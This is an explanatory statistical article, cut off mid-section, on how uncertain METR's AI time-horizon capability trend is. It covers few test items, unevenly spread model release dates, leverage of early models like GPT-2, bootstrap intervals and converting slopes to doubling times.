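# How uncertain is an AI capability trend when test items are few or unevenly dated?

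## What a capability trend is made of

A capability trend describes how quickly AI models improve at some kind of work. To build one, an analyst gives the same test to models released at different dates, turns each model's result into a single number, plots that number at the model's release date and fits a line through the points. The slope of the line is the rise in capability per year. Forecasters extend the line to estimate when models will reach a higher level, and the further they extend it, the more an error in the slope throws off the estimate. The size of the slope error depends on the number of questions in the test, the number of models tested and their release dates.

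The most widely discussed AI capability trend comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit that measures capability in human working time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page for its current results, defines the 50% time horizon as the task duration, in human expert time, at which an AI agent is expected to succeed half the time. An agent is an AI model together with its scaffold, the software through which the model runs commands and reads the results. The time horizon does not measure how long the model works, and models that solve a task usually finish it much faster than people do. METR publishes its data, which both its staff and outside statisticians have used to argue about how strong a conclusion the trend supports.

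### The items

The smallest unit of a benchmark is the item, a single task with its own scoring rule. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time-horizon method with 170 items. One asks which of four files is a shell script, and takes a person 3 seconds. Another, at 56 minutes, asks for a Python script that converts data from one format to another, where the solver has to infer the conversion rules from examples. An 8-hour item calls for custom graphics-processor code that makes a tool for testing trading strategies thirty times faster. The items came from three collections:

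| Collection | Items in 2025 | Human time per item | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity, general reasoning |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | open-ended machine-learning research engineering |
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | single steps of software work, such as picking a file or completing a word of code |

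Many items are similar to one another. For instance, crosswords of different sizes form one task family in HCAST, and a model that can make one can probably make the next, so nine crosswords provide less information than nine unrelated tasks. Items are also sparse in part of the difficulty range, because SWAA items take people at most half a minute, while most HCAST items take more than four minutes.

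METR paid professionals to attempt the longer items and had its own employees time the SWAA items. An item's human time is the geometric mean (the average on a logarithmic scale) of the times from successful attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), an outside reanalysis by two Berkeley statisticians, reports that items typically have only about four human attempts each, and that 29% of items use an expert's value instead of timings.

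Their figures refer to Time Horizon 1.1, the suite of 228 items that METR introduced in January 2026. METR added 73 items, all from HCAST, removed 15 and revised 53. The number of items of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though only 5 of them have measured human times. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented a further update, with METR's newer evaluations, on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

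### From items to a horizon

METR's estimate has two stages. In the first, Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times on each item and recorded every run as a success or a failure, with a threshold near human performance for items that have graded scores. For each model they then fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

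$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta_m(\log_2 h_m - \log_2 t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $t$ is the item's human time, $h_m$ is the horizon of model $m$, and $\beta_m$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h_m$, the bracket is zero and $\sigma(0) = 1/2$, so $h_m$ is the 50% time horizon.

Their results also suggest a plausible size for $\beta_m$. The horizon for 80% success is four to six times shorter than the one for 50%, and a fivefold gap implies a $\beta_m$ of about 0.6 per doubling of task time. With that steepness, OpenAI's model o1, whose horizon they put at 39 minutes, should solve about 65% of tasks half as long as its horizon, 35% of tasks twice as long and 23% of tasks four times as long. The success rate therefore falls gradually as tasks get longer, and a model still solves many tasks beyond its horizon. OpenAI's o3, for example,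 had a horizon of 110 minutes and solved several tasks of more than four hours. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a data page from an institute that tracks AI progress, at one point describes the horizon as the longest task a model can complete, but the procedure it sets out further down is the logistic one.

Each item from a family of $n$ items gets the weight $1/\sqrt{n}$, which keeps large task families from dominating the fit. Nine crosswords, for example, together count as much as three unrelated tasks.

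The curve is related to item response theory, the statistical method behind many school examinations, which infers a question's difficulty from who answers it correctly. METR instead fixes difficulty in advance as the logarithm of human time. This gives the result a readable unit but assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on the 228 items with 26 AI models and found that it fails between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty for AI hardly rises with human time. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth is exponential, and they note that this stage does not use release dates.

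### From horizons to a slope

Release dates enter in the second stage. Each model now contributes one dated point: its release date on the horizontal axis, the logarithm of its horizon on the vertical one. The first version of GPT-4, for example, gives a point at March 2023 and 3.5 minutes in Time Horizon 1.1. Through these points goes a straight line,

$$\log_2 h_m = a + b\,D_m + e_m$$

where $D_m$ is the release date in years, $b$ is the slope in doublings a year, $a$ fixes the height of the line and $e_m$ is the distance by which model $m$ misses it. Ordinary least squares picks the $a$ and $b$ that make the sum of the squared misses as small as possible. The doubling time is $1/b$.

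Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for models from 2019 to 2025. This is a slope of 365/207, or 1.76 doublings a year, and since $2^{1.76}$ is about 3.4, horizons grew 3.4-fold a year. (A program that fits natural logarithms would report a slope of 1.22, which can be converted to 1.76 doublings a year by dividing by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2.) As a rough check from the end points, GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds and o3, released 6.2 years later, had one of 110 minutes. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or 11.7 doublings, at a rate of 1.9 a year and a doubling time of 193 days. The fitted line is a little flatter because o3 lies above it.

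The same conversion applied to the fits in Time Horizon 1.1 shows how much the answer depends on the period:

| Fit | Doubling time (days) | Doublings a year | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2019–2025 | 207 | 1.76 | 3.4-fold |
| METR, from 2019 | 196.5 | 1.86 | 3.6-fold |
| METR, from 2023 | 130.8 | 2.79 | 6.9-fold |
| METR, from 2024 | 88.6 | 4.12 | 17-fold |

A forecast depends far more on the slope of the line than on its height. Kwa and colleagues showed this using o1's horizon of 39 minutes. A horizon of one working month, which they set at 167 hours, is about eight doublings longer, and would take 4.8 years to reach at the 218 days per doubling they used for this example. If o1's true horizon were half as long, reaching one month would take one more doubling, or 0.6 years. If the doubling time were twice as long, it would take another 4.8 years. In a later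 note for METR, one of the paper's main authors also considered the long-run slope and its extrapolation the most important numbers, ahead of any one model's exact horizon.

Errors in the human timings also affect the slope less than they affect the horizons. If every human time in the suite were too short by the same factor, every horizon would be too short by that factor, and on a logarithmic scale the whole line would drop without tilting. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty of the human timings through both stages. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic timing error as large as the spread between people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The slope is protected only against errors that all items share, so timings that were too short for long items but right for short ones would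 tilt the line.

### Standard error, confidence interval, power

Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 items correctly. Another 100 items of the same kind would probably give a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical size of such a deviation over repeated measurements. For $n$ independent items and a true success rate $p$, it is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, or 5 percentage points here. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items, so with only 25 items it would be 10 points.

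A 95% confidence interval is a range from a procedure that, over many repetitions, captures the true value 95% of the time. It extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate, so it runs from 40% to 60% for the hundred items and from 30% to 70% for the twenty-five.

METR's items are not independent, so the simple formula does not apply, and METR uses a hierarchical bootstrap instead. This method redraws task families at random from the existing ones, then items within the families, then runs within the items, and repeats the estimate on each redrawn data set. Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times and obtained an interval of 166 to 240 days for the doubling time, or 1.5 to 2.2 doublings a year. The intervals for single models are much wider in proportion. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the METR update gives 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The interval was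 even wider under the old suite, and the METR note acknowledges that it was unclear whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Suppose one model's true success rate is 50% and its successor's is 60%, and each is tested on its own random set of items. With 100 items each, a conventional test at the 5% level would detect the improvement only about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for 400 items each. When a study with low power finds no change, the result is therefore only weak evidence that there was none.

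### Why people shrink benchmarks

More items give smaller standard errors, and the most obvious reason to use fewer is cost. Timing humans on the 170 items took more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours, and the computing bill for running the models included roughly 50,000 hours' worth of high-end AI processor time. According to the METR note, building tasks and timing people were so expensive that the team did the least work that would establish a sufficiently robust result, and the data are too thin for some analyses of subsets.

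Leaks also reduce the number of usable test items. If an item's text or solution gets into a model's training data, a correct answer may reflect memory rather than skill. METR keeps most HCAST items unpublished for this reason. An analyst who distrusts the public items can fit the trend to private ones alone, but one refit of METR's trend to 32 private tasks started a dispute over how much can be inferred from so few tasks.

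Other items turn out to be faulty. The tasks that METR removed or rewrote in January 2026 generally had confusing instructions, errors in the scoring code, or loopholes that let a model score without doing the work. Keeping such items is also a problem, because having more of them gives a more precise estimate of something other than the capability the test is meant to measure.

Some readers care about only one domain. According to the METR note, horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, while horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. Someone worried about cyberattacks has good reason to look at the cybersecurity items alone, which are only a fraction of the 228.

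### Few items, or few models

Having few items makes each dated point on the trend less precise. The slope is affected less than the wide intervals for single models suggest, because the errors are similar across models. Items that take humans the same time differ widely in how hard they are for AI, and a sample that happens to include easy ones raises every model's estimated horizon. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between models in which tasks they complete, which made them more confident in the slope than in any single horizon. Adding items makes the points more precise. When METR doubled its number of the longest tasks, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

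A trend line fitted to few dated points is uncertain, and adding test items does not fix this. Even if every model's horizon were measured perfectly, the models would scatter around the line, because some really are ahead of the trend for their date and others behind it. The line's slope is also less certain when the release dates are close together. METR's bootstrap resamples families, items and runs but keeps the list of models fixed, so the interval of 166 to 240 days mostly reflects the shortage of items. Kwa and colleagues treated the choice of models as a separate source of noise in a sensitivity analysis, and they had low confidence in their fit to 2024 and 2025 alone because it used only seven frontier models.

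The team ran into this problem early, in a first version of the study that used only HCAST and RE-Bench. It covered nine models from 2023 and 2024, only two of them from 2023. With two later models added, the estimated doubling time was about six months, with very wide error bars, and a fit to the 2024 models alone gave about three months. The team needed data from older models, but those models could not do the tasks. GPT-3, for example, solved none of the HCAST items. So the team wrote the SWAA items, on which GPT-3 succeeds 65% of the time and GPT-2 40%. These items were useful mainly because they let the team include older models, which added dated points back to 2019.

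That remedy has limits because an evaluator who writes new items still cannot add models to a past year. Old models also become unavailable. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models for Time Horizon 1.1, partly because companies had withdrawn some of them, and the fit from 2019 still uses the original estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. In Epoch AI's analysis of whether AI progress has accelerated, the limiting factor was similarly the supply of benchmarks that span a wide enough range of model releases.

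## How the spread of dates sets the uncertainty of the slope

The spread of release dates limits the precision of a trend even when every date is right. An error of one doubling in either model's horizon changes the slope between two models by twelve doublings a year if they came out a month apart, but by a sixth of a doubling a year if they came out six years apart. The formula for the standard error of a least-squares slope extends this to any number of models.

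### The standard error of a slope

Let $y_m$ be the base-2 logarithm of model $m$'s horizon and $\bar D$ the mean of the release dates $D_m$. The least-squares slope is

$$b = \frac{\sum_m (D_m-\bar D)\,y_m}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_m (D_m-\bar D)^2$$

The slope is a weighted sum of the log horizons, in which model $m$ has weight $(D_m-\bar D)/S$ and $S$ is the date spread in squared years. The weights are negative for early models and positive for late ones, and they add up to zero, so an error shared equally by all models cancels out.

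Now suppose that the remaining errors are independent and have the same standard deviation $\sigma$. The variance of a weighted sum is then $\sigma^2$ times the sum of the squared weights, and the squared weights add up to $S/S^2 = 1/S$. So

$$\mathrm{SE}(b) = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{S}}, \qquad \text{with } \sigma \text{ estimated by } s = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_m e_m^2}{n-2}}$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $e_m$ is model $m$'s miss. The divisor is $n-2$ because the fit has already used two free numbers, $a$ and $b$, to bring the line close to the points. The residual standard deviation $s$ mixes errors of measurement with real scatter about the trend.

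For $n$ evenly spaced points over a span of $L$ years, the date spread is $L^2 n(n+1)/\big(12(n-1)\big)$, or roughly $nL^2/12$ when there are many points. The standard error is then about

$$\mathrm{SE}(b) \approx \frac{\sigma}{L}\sqrt{\frac{12}{n}}$$

It falls in proportion to the span, but only with the square root of the number of points. A third of the span with the same number of points therefore triples the standard error. A shorter period usually contains fewer models too, and if their number also drops to a third, the standard error grows by $3\sqrt3$, or about 5.2. (That is the value for long series. Going from 12 points to 4, the exact factor is 4.4.)

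### The dates of twelve frontier models

Kwa and colleagues fitted their trend to twelve frontier models, dating each by its developer's first public announcement. *AI Doubling Rate*, a course page that reproduces METR's data, lists the release dates. Up to o3, it has twelve models with a longer horizon than every earlier model. These are presumably the same twelve, since a least-squares line through them has a doubling time of 207.5 days, compared with 207 in the paper. The horizons below are METR's later values for the original suite, so o3's is 94 minutes instead of the paper's 110.

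| Model | Release date | Horizon | Years from mean date | Squared | Leverage among 12 | Leverage without the first 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14 Feb 2019 | 2.4 s | −4.42 | 19.52 | 0.53 | – |
| GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 | 8.9 s | −3.13 | 9.83 | 0.31 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 15 Mar 2022 | 36.3 s | −1.34 | 1.79 | 0.12 | – |
| GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | 5.4 min | −0.34 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 Nov 2023 | 8.5 min | +0.31 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
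| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 9.2 min | +0.82 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 Jun 2024 | 18.7 min | +0.93 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| o1-preview | 12 Sep 2024 | 22.0 min | +1.16 | 1.34 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 22 Oct 2024 | 29.6 min | +1.27 | 1.61 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| o1 | 5 Dec 2024 | 41.1 min | +1.39 | 1.93 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 Feb 2025 | 56.1 min | +1.61 | 2.59 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
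| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 94 min | +1.75 | 3.06 | 0.15 | 0.28 |

The squared distances add up to a date spread of 43.4 squared years. GPT-2 contributes 45% of it and GPT-3 another 23%. The nine models from GPT-4 onwards together contribute 28%.

Removing the three oldest models also moves the mean date from July 2023 to July 2024 and leaves the other nine with a date spread of only 3.5 squared years, a twelfth of the original. With the same residual standard deviation, the standard error of the slope would be 3.5 times as large. In the actual fits, the residual standard deviation is 0.56 doublings for the twelve models (a typical miss by a factor of about 1.5) and 0.50 for the nine. The slope is 1.76 doublings a year with a standard error of 0.085 for the twelve, and 1.93 with a standard error of 0.27 for the nine, so dropping a quarter of the models makes the standard error about three times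 as large.

METR's bootstrap intervals also widen when the early models are left out. On the original suite, with models up to November 2025, the interval for the doubling time is 162 to 223 days for the fit from 2019 and 129 to 211 days for the fit from 2023. In doublings a year, these are 1.64 to 2.25 and 1.73 to 2.83, so the second interval is 1.8 times as wide, less than the factor of 2.7 that the release dates alone would predict. The increase is probably smaller because the bootstrap resamples items but not models. METR tested the models since 2023 largely on the same long items, so much of their item error cancels in the slope, whereas GPT-2's horizon depends on the short SWAA items.

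### One wrong early point

The leverage of a dated point is

$$h_m = \frac1n + \frac{(D_m-\bar D)^2}{S}$$

If model $m$'s horizon doubles, the fitted line at that model's date rises by $h_m$ doublings, where $h_m$ is the model's leverage. Leverages in a straight-line fit always add to 2, so the average among twelve models is 0.17, and GPT-2's leverage is more than three times that.

An error of one doubling in model $m$'s horizon changes the slope by $(D_m-\bar D)/S$. If GPT-2's true horizon were 4.8 seconds instead of 2.4, the slope would fall by 0.10 doublings a year and the doubling time would rise from 207.5 to 220 days. If it were 24 seconds, the doubling time would be 257 days. GPT-4's release date is close to the mean, so an error of one doubling in its horizon would change the doubling time by only one day.

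High leverage also makes an error harder to see. The line moves 0.53 doublings towards GPT-2 for every doubling of error in GPT-2's horizon, so only the other 0.47 appears as distance from the line. In the fit above, GPT-2 lies an unremarkable 0.47 doublings above the line, but it lies 1.02 doublings above a line fitted to the other eleven models, which has a doubling time of 196 days. GPT-3.5 lies farthest from the original line, with about half the predicted horizon, yet leaving it out changes the doubling time by only four days. An analyst who looks for suspicious points by their distance from the line would therefore check GPT-3.5 and overlook GPT-2.

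There are two reasons to check GPT-2's horizon. First, GPT-2 could not run in METR's scaffold, so Kwa and colleagues gave it a score of zero on all HCAST and RE-Bench items because the much stronger GPT-3 had scored zero on them. They report that removing these assumed zeros has a negligible effect. Second, their logistic curve does not account for lucky guesses, although some SWAA items are multiple-choice with a one-in-four chance of guessing right. This affects only GPT-2 and GPT-3, and they judged that it does not meaningfully change the results. Correcting for guessing would lower both models' horizons and make the trend steeper.

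When an analyst drops the oldest models, the leverage shifts to the oldest that remain. In the fit to the remaining nine, GPT-4 has a leverage of 0.62 and contributes half of the date spread. An error of one doubling in its horizon changes the slope by 0.38 doublings a year, 48 times as much as in the fit to all twelve.

When METR revised its suite, for example, it lowered its horizon estimate for the first GPT-4 from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, and for the November 2023 version (GPT-4 Turbo in the table) from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Changing only these two values in the fits above leaves the twelve-model doubling time at 208 days but shortens the nine-model one from 189 to 151 days. METR found the same contrast when it re-estimated its models, including some recent ones whose horizons rose. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, while the one since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days.

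The horizons of that period also depend most on the choice of statistical model. Nguyen and Fithian found that their better-fitting curves changed the estimates most for AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and moved some of them outside METR's 95% intervals. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o are in this range. This matters a great deal for a trend that starts in 2023, but hardly affects the trend since 2019, for which these three models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the lowest leverages in the table.

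### Where to put the points

An experimenter who could choose the dates, and who knew that the trend was a straight line, would put half the points at the start of the period and half at the end. The date spread would then be $nL^2/4$, the largest possible, compared with about $nL^2/12$ for even spacing. Six models released on GPT-2's date and six on o3's would have a date spread of 114 squared years instead of 43.4, which would make the standard error of the slope 38% smaller.

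If all the items date from the two ends of the period, the data cannot show whether the trend is a straight line. A straight line, an accelerating curve and a curve that levels off can all pass through the same two averages, and only items dated in between can distinguish them. To measure curvature as precisely as possible, an experimenter would put a quarter of the items at each end and half in the middle. This halves the variance of the dates compared with the two-ended design and makes the slope's standard error $\sqrt2$ times as large.

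Evaluators can't control when models are released, but they do choose which ones to test. Adding a model to $n$ others, at distance $d$ from their mean date, increases the date spread by $d^2 n/(n+1)$. Adding one more model from February 2019 to the twelve above would increase the spread by 18.0 squared years. The five further models that set records between July and November 2025 together added 16.6. A second model as old as GPT-2 would therefore have reduced the uncertainty of the long-run slope more than all five did, provided its horizon was equally well measured and growth followed one line throughout.

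That last condition is in dispute. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis posted in an online forum, mainly uses the Time Horizon 1.1 data, which begin in 2023. Its author doubts that the earlier points are worth including in a forecast. Four trend shapes, including a straight line on the logarithmic scale and an accelerating curve, fitted the data since 2023 about equally well. Adding the older AI models produced a visible kink that was hard to fit with a single smooth trend. A commenter replied that shapes other than a straight line or a slight acceleration would probably fit the full series badly.

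Both positions are reasonable because they concern different quantities. Including the early models gives a precise estimate of the average growth rate since 2019. But if the pace changed in 2024, that average is a poor guide to 2027, even if its standard error is small. The twelve models show some sign of a change, since the five from GPT-4 Turbo to the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet lie on or below the fitted line and the three after them lie above it.

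### Few points and Student's t

The usual rule of two standard errors to either side assumes that the analyst knows $\sigma$. In practice $\sigma$ has to come from the same few points, and a lucky set of points that happen to lie close to a line gives an $s$ that is too small. Student's t distribution allows for this by widening the interval, and the fewer the points, the larger the multiplier:

| Dated points | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 12 | very many |
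|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard errors on each side of a 95% interval | 12.7 | 4.30 | 3.18 | 2.57 | 2.36 | 2.23 | 1.96 |

When a shorter span also leaves fewer points, the slope's 95% interval widens more than its standard error because the multiplier grows too. For example, cutting 12 evenly spaced points to 4 and the span to a third makes the standard error 4.4 times as large and the 95% interval about 8.5 times as wide.

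A line fitted only to the seven models from 2024 and 2025 illustrates the risk. Its residual standard deviation is 0.25 doublings, less than half the value for all twelve models. But with seven points, a 95% interval for the true $\sigma$ runs from about 0.16 to 0.61, so recent models may well scatter as much as the whole series does. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a public collection of mathematical programming problems and also estimates its doubling time from only seven points. The paper presents that doubling time as a compact description of its data, not a stable law of progress, and adds that each horizon is sensitive to the human times used to estimate it.

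Student's t does not correct for dependence between the errors. Two models from one developer may share training data and methods, and may both be ahead of the trend for the same reason. They then provide less information than two unrelated models, so the true uncertainty is greater than the table implies. The rule for choosing frontier models also makes the uncertainty look too small, because a model enters the series only if it beats all its predecessors, which keeps many weak results out of the scatter.

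### Points of unequal precision

Ordinary least squares treats every dated point as equally precise. If the measurement errors differ, the slope is still right on average, but it is less precise than it could be and the simple standard error is no longer correct. Weighted least squares gives model $m$ a weight $w_m = 1/\sigma_m^2$, where $\sigma_m$ is the standard deviation of that model's own error, and replaces the sums above by weighted ones:

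$$b_w = \frac{\sum_m w_m (D_m-\bar D_w)\,y_m}{\sum_m w_m (D_m-\bar D_w)^2}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(b_w) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_m w_m (D_m-\bar D_w)^2}}$$

where $\bar D_w$ is the weighted mean date. Precise points now count for more, and a distant date helps less if its horizon is poorly measured.

Kwa and colleagues found that weighting made little difference to their fit. A likely reason is that the error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction for every model, according to METR's (2026) note on the limitations of time horizons. On a logarithmic scale, that is a standard error of about half a doubling for each model, so the models get roughly equal weights. METR adds that the bars are wider for recent models such as Claude Opus 4.5 because the benchmark is running out of items that are hard enough. On the original suite, the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 110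 to 1,268 minutes. This corresponds to a standard error of 0.90 doublings, compared with 0.45 for o3, so Claude Opus 4.5 would get a quarter of o3's weight.

A quarter is too low because the variance $\sigma_m^2$ should include the scatter about the trend as well as the measurement error. If that scatter had a standard deviation of 0.4 doublings, Claude Opus 4.5 would have nearly 0.4 times the weight of o3. An analyst who leaves out the scatter lets a few well-measured models determine the line and gets a standard error that is too small.

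Weighting is therefore worthwhile when measurement errors are both very unequal and large compared with the scatter. It cannot fix the problem when the suite only supports a lower limit on a model's horizon. METR marks measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the Time Horizon 1.1 suite. The models with these measurements are the newest in the series, at the end of the line, where an error affects the slope most. Treating such a measurement as "at least 16 hours" in the fit is safer than giving it an exact figure with a small weight.

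### From a slope interval to a doubling-time interval

Most readers prefer a doubling time to a slope, but the errors of a least-squares fit are roughly symmetrical for the slope. Taking the reciprocal stretches the side of slow growth. The safe procedure is to compute the interval for the slope, $b \pm t\cdot\mathrm{SE}(b)$, where $t$ is the multiplier from Student's distribution, and then convert its two ends. The results for three sets of models from the table of release dates are:

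| Models | Slope (doublings a year) | 95% interval | Doubling time (days) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 1.76 | 1.57 to 1.95 | 207.5 | 187 to 233 |
| Nine, from GPT-4 to o3 | 1.93 | 1.30 to 2.57 | 189 | 142 to 280 |
| Three, from GPT-4 to GPT-4o | 0.67 | −2.17 to 3.51 | 542 | unbounded |

With all twelve models, the interval for the doubling time is only slightly lopsided. With the nine, it extends 47 days below the estimate and 91 days above it. A common shortcut is to assume that errors in the doubling time are symmetrical. For the nine models, this would give an interval of 127 to 250 days, which makes very fast growth look more plausible than it is and slow growth less plausible. The Bayesian interval in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* also extends further above the estimate than below it, as expected. It runs from 3.7 to 5.1 months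 around a doubling time of 4.3 months. In doublings a year, it is almost symmetrical, extending 0.44 below the estimate and 0.45 above it.

A bootstrap interval need not have this shape, because its shape depends on the slopes fitted to the redrawn data. The interval of 166 to 240 days in Kwa and colleagues extends further below the estimate of 207 than above it, so the slopes in their redrawn data varied further above the estimated slope than below it. The interval is also wider than the 187 to 233 days in the table. The formula measures uncertainty only from the scatter of the points, so it can miss the error from an unlucky draw of items, which can tilt the whole line without adding scatter.

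The three models in the last row lie almost exactly on a line, but with three points the multiplier is 12.7 and the slope's interval includes zero. As the slope falls towards zero, the doubling time grows without limit. If the slope is negative, horizons shrink and the reciprocal gives a halving time. The data are therefore compatible with any doubling time above 104 days, with no growth, and with any halving time of 168 days or more. Statisticians call this Fieller's problem, after Edgar Fieller, who worked out confidence limits for a ratio whose denominator may be zero.

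If the analyst converts both ends of the slope interval to doubling times without checking their signs, the result here is "−168 to 104 days", which excludes the estimate of 542 days. Averaging doubling times across bootstrap samples is also unreliable, because a few samples with slopes near zero can have doubling times of decades and dominate the average. When the slope's interval includes zero, the analyst should report the slope with its interval and give only a lower limit for the doubling time, which is 104 days in this case.

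## What happens to the uncertainty when test items are removed

Removing items from a benchmark makes every model's score less certain. How much this affects the trend's slope depends on which items are removed and whether the resulting errors are the same for all models.

### Why a point misses the line

A model's dated point can lie off the trend line for three reasons. The model may really be ahead of the trend for its date or behind it, which is scatter about the trend. The items may happen to suit it well or badly, which is item sampling error. And the same model can pass an item on one run and fail it on the next. If these errors are independent, their variances add up. With $k$ items and $r$ runs per item,

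$$\sigma^2 = \tau^2 + \frac{1}{k}\left(v_{\text{item}} + \frac{v_{\text{run}}}{r}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation in the slope formula $\mathrm{SE}(b)=\sigma/\sqrt{S}$, $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the scatter, $v_{\text{item}}$ is the variance between items and $v_{\text{run}}$ the variance between runs on one item.

The square-root rule comes from averaging. The variances of $k$ independent results add up to $k$ times the variance of one result. Averaging divides the sum by $k$ and its variance by $k^2$, which leaves $1/k$ of the variance of one result and $1/\sqrt{k}$ of its standard deviation. A horizon comes from a fitted curve instead of an average, but with many items its error shrinks at the same rate. Keeping a random fraction $f$ of the items therefore multiplies the item sampling error by $1/\sqrt{f}$, so keeping a quarter of the items doubles the error.

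The scatter $\tau$ stays the same however many items there are. Suppose that the twelve frontier models from GPT-2 to o3 have a scatter of 0.50 doublings and independent item errors of 0.25. Together these give 0.56, the residual standard deviation of the actual fit, although the split between them is only an assumption. With the models' date spread of 43.4 squared years, the standard error of the slope grows as follows:

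| Items kept | Item error multiplied by | Standard error of the slope | Slope error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1 | 0.085 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1.41 | 0.093 | 1.10 |
| 1/4 | 2 | 0.107 | 1.26 |
| 1/8 | 2.83 | 0.131 | 1.55 |
| 1/16 | 4 | 0.170 | 2 |

When scatter accounts for most of the uncertainty, removing half of the items reduces the slope's precision by only 10%. Even an unlimited number of items would lower the standard error by only 11%.

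### Errors that several models share

The table assumes that each model's item error is unrelated to the others'. But all models attempt the same items, so part of the error is common to all of them and cancels out of the slope.

The cancellation is incomplete because different items determine different models' horizons. GPT-2's horizon depends almost entirely on the SWAA items, which take people seconds, while o3's depends on items that take people minutes to many hours. If the SWAA items are easier for AI models than other items of the same length, the estimated horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3 rise and o3's stays the same. An error of one doubling in both early horizons changes the slope by $(4.42+3.13)/43.4$, or 0.17 doublings a year. This tilts the whole line but adds little scatter around it.

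METR's published interval suggests that this tilting matters more than the scatter. Its range of 166 to 240 days corresponds to a standard error of about 0.17 doublings a year, twice the 0.085 implied by the scatter of the points. Combining this with the real scatter assumed above gives a total of 0.19. With a random quarter of the items, the total would have been about 0.35, nearly double, so the square-root rule is close to right for METR's long-run trend. The table applies to a benchmark whose items are informative about every model in the series.

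### How the hierarchical bootstrap works

In each round of the bootstrap, METR draws as many task families as the suite has, with replacement, so some families appear two or three times and about 37% don't appear at all. It draws items within each drawn family the same way, and for each item it draws from the model's recorded runs. It then recomputes the family weights, refits each model's curve and refits the line. The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting slopes. The limits for a single model have a similar meaning, so METR's lower limit of 1 hour 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 means that 2.5% of the redrawn suites gave a shorter horizon.

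This procedure measures the uncertainty that comes from having few families, items and runs. It can't add kinds of task that the original suite lacks, and it assumes that the logistic curve and the human times are correct. Its results are also unstable when there are few families to redraw. The 66 SWAA items belong to only five families, and roughly a tenth of the redrawn suites include at most two draws of SWAA families. In those suites, the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3 depend on one or two kinds of question.

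Whether all models get the same redrawn items affects the uncertainty in the slope but not the interval for a single model. METR's descriptions differ on whether they do. Kwa and colleagues argue that correlated errors make the slope more certain than any single horizon, and their argument assumes a common set of items. But a March 2026 METR note on modelling assumptions describes a bootstrap that runs independently for each model.

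A rough calculation suggests that METR redraws the items jointly for the trend. With separate redraws, the models' errors would be independent, and the variance of the slope would be

$$\mathrm{Var}(b) = \frac{\sum_m (D_m-\bar D)^2\,\sigma_m^2}{S^2}$$

where $\sigma_m$ is the standard error of model $m$'s log horizon. On the original suite, fourteen models since 2023 set a record when they came out. With $\sigma_m$ taken from the published interval of each model, and half a doubling for the few that lack one, the 95% interval for their slope would be about 0.8 doublings a year wide. METR's is 1.10. Models released close together depend on many of the same items, so a common redraw can push several late models in the same direction and tilt the line, which separate redraws would rarely do. The intervals are skewed, so the comparison is only approximate. But if it is right, the correlation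 between models makes the interval for the recent trend wider, not narrower.

### Families and repeated runs

The square-root rule counts independent items. If the results of $n$ items in a family have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, the family provides as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

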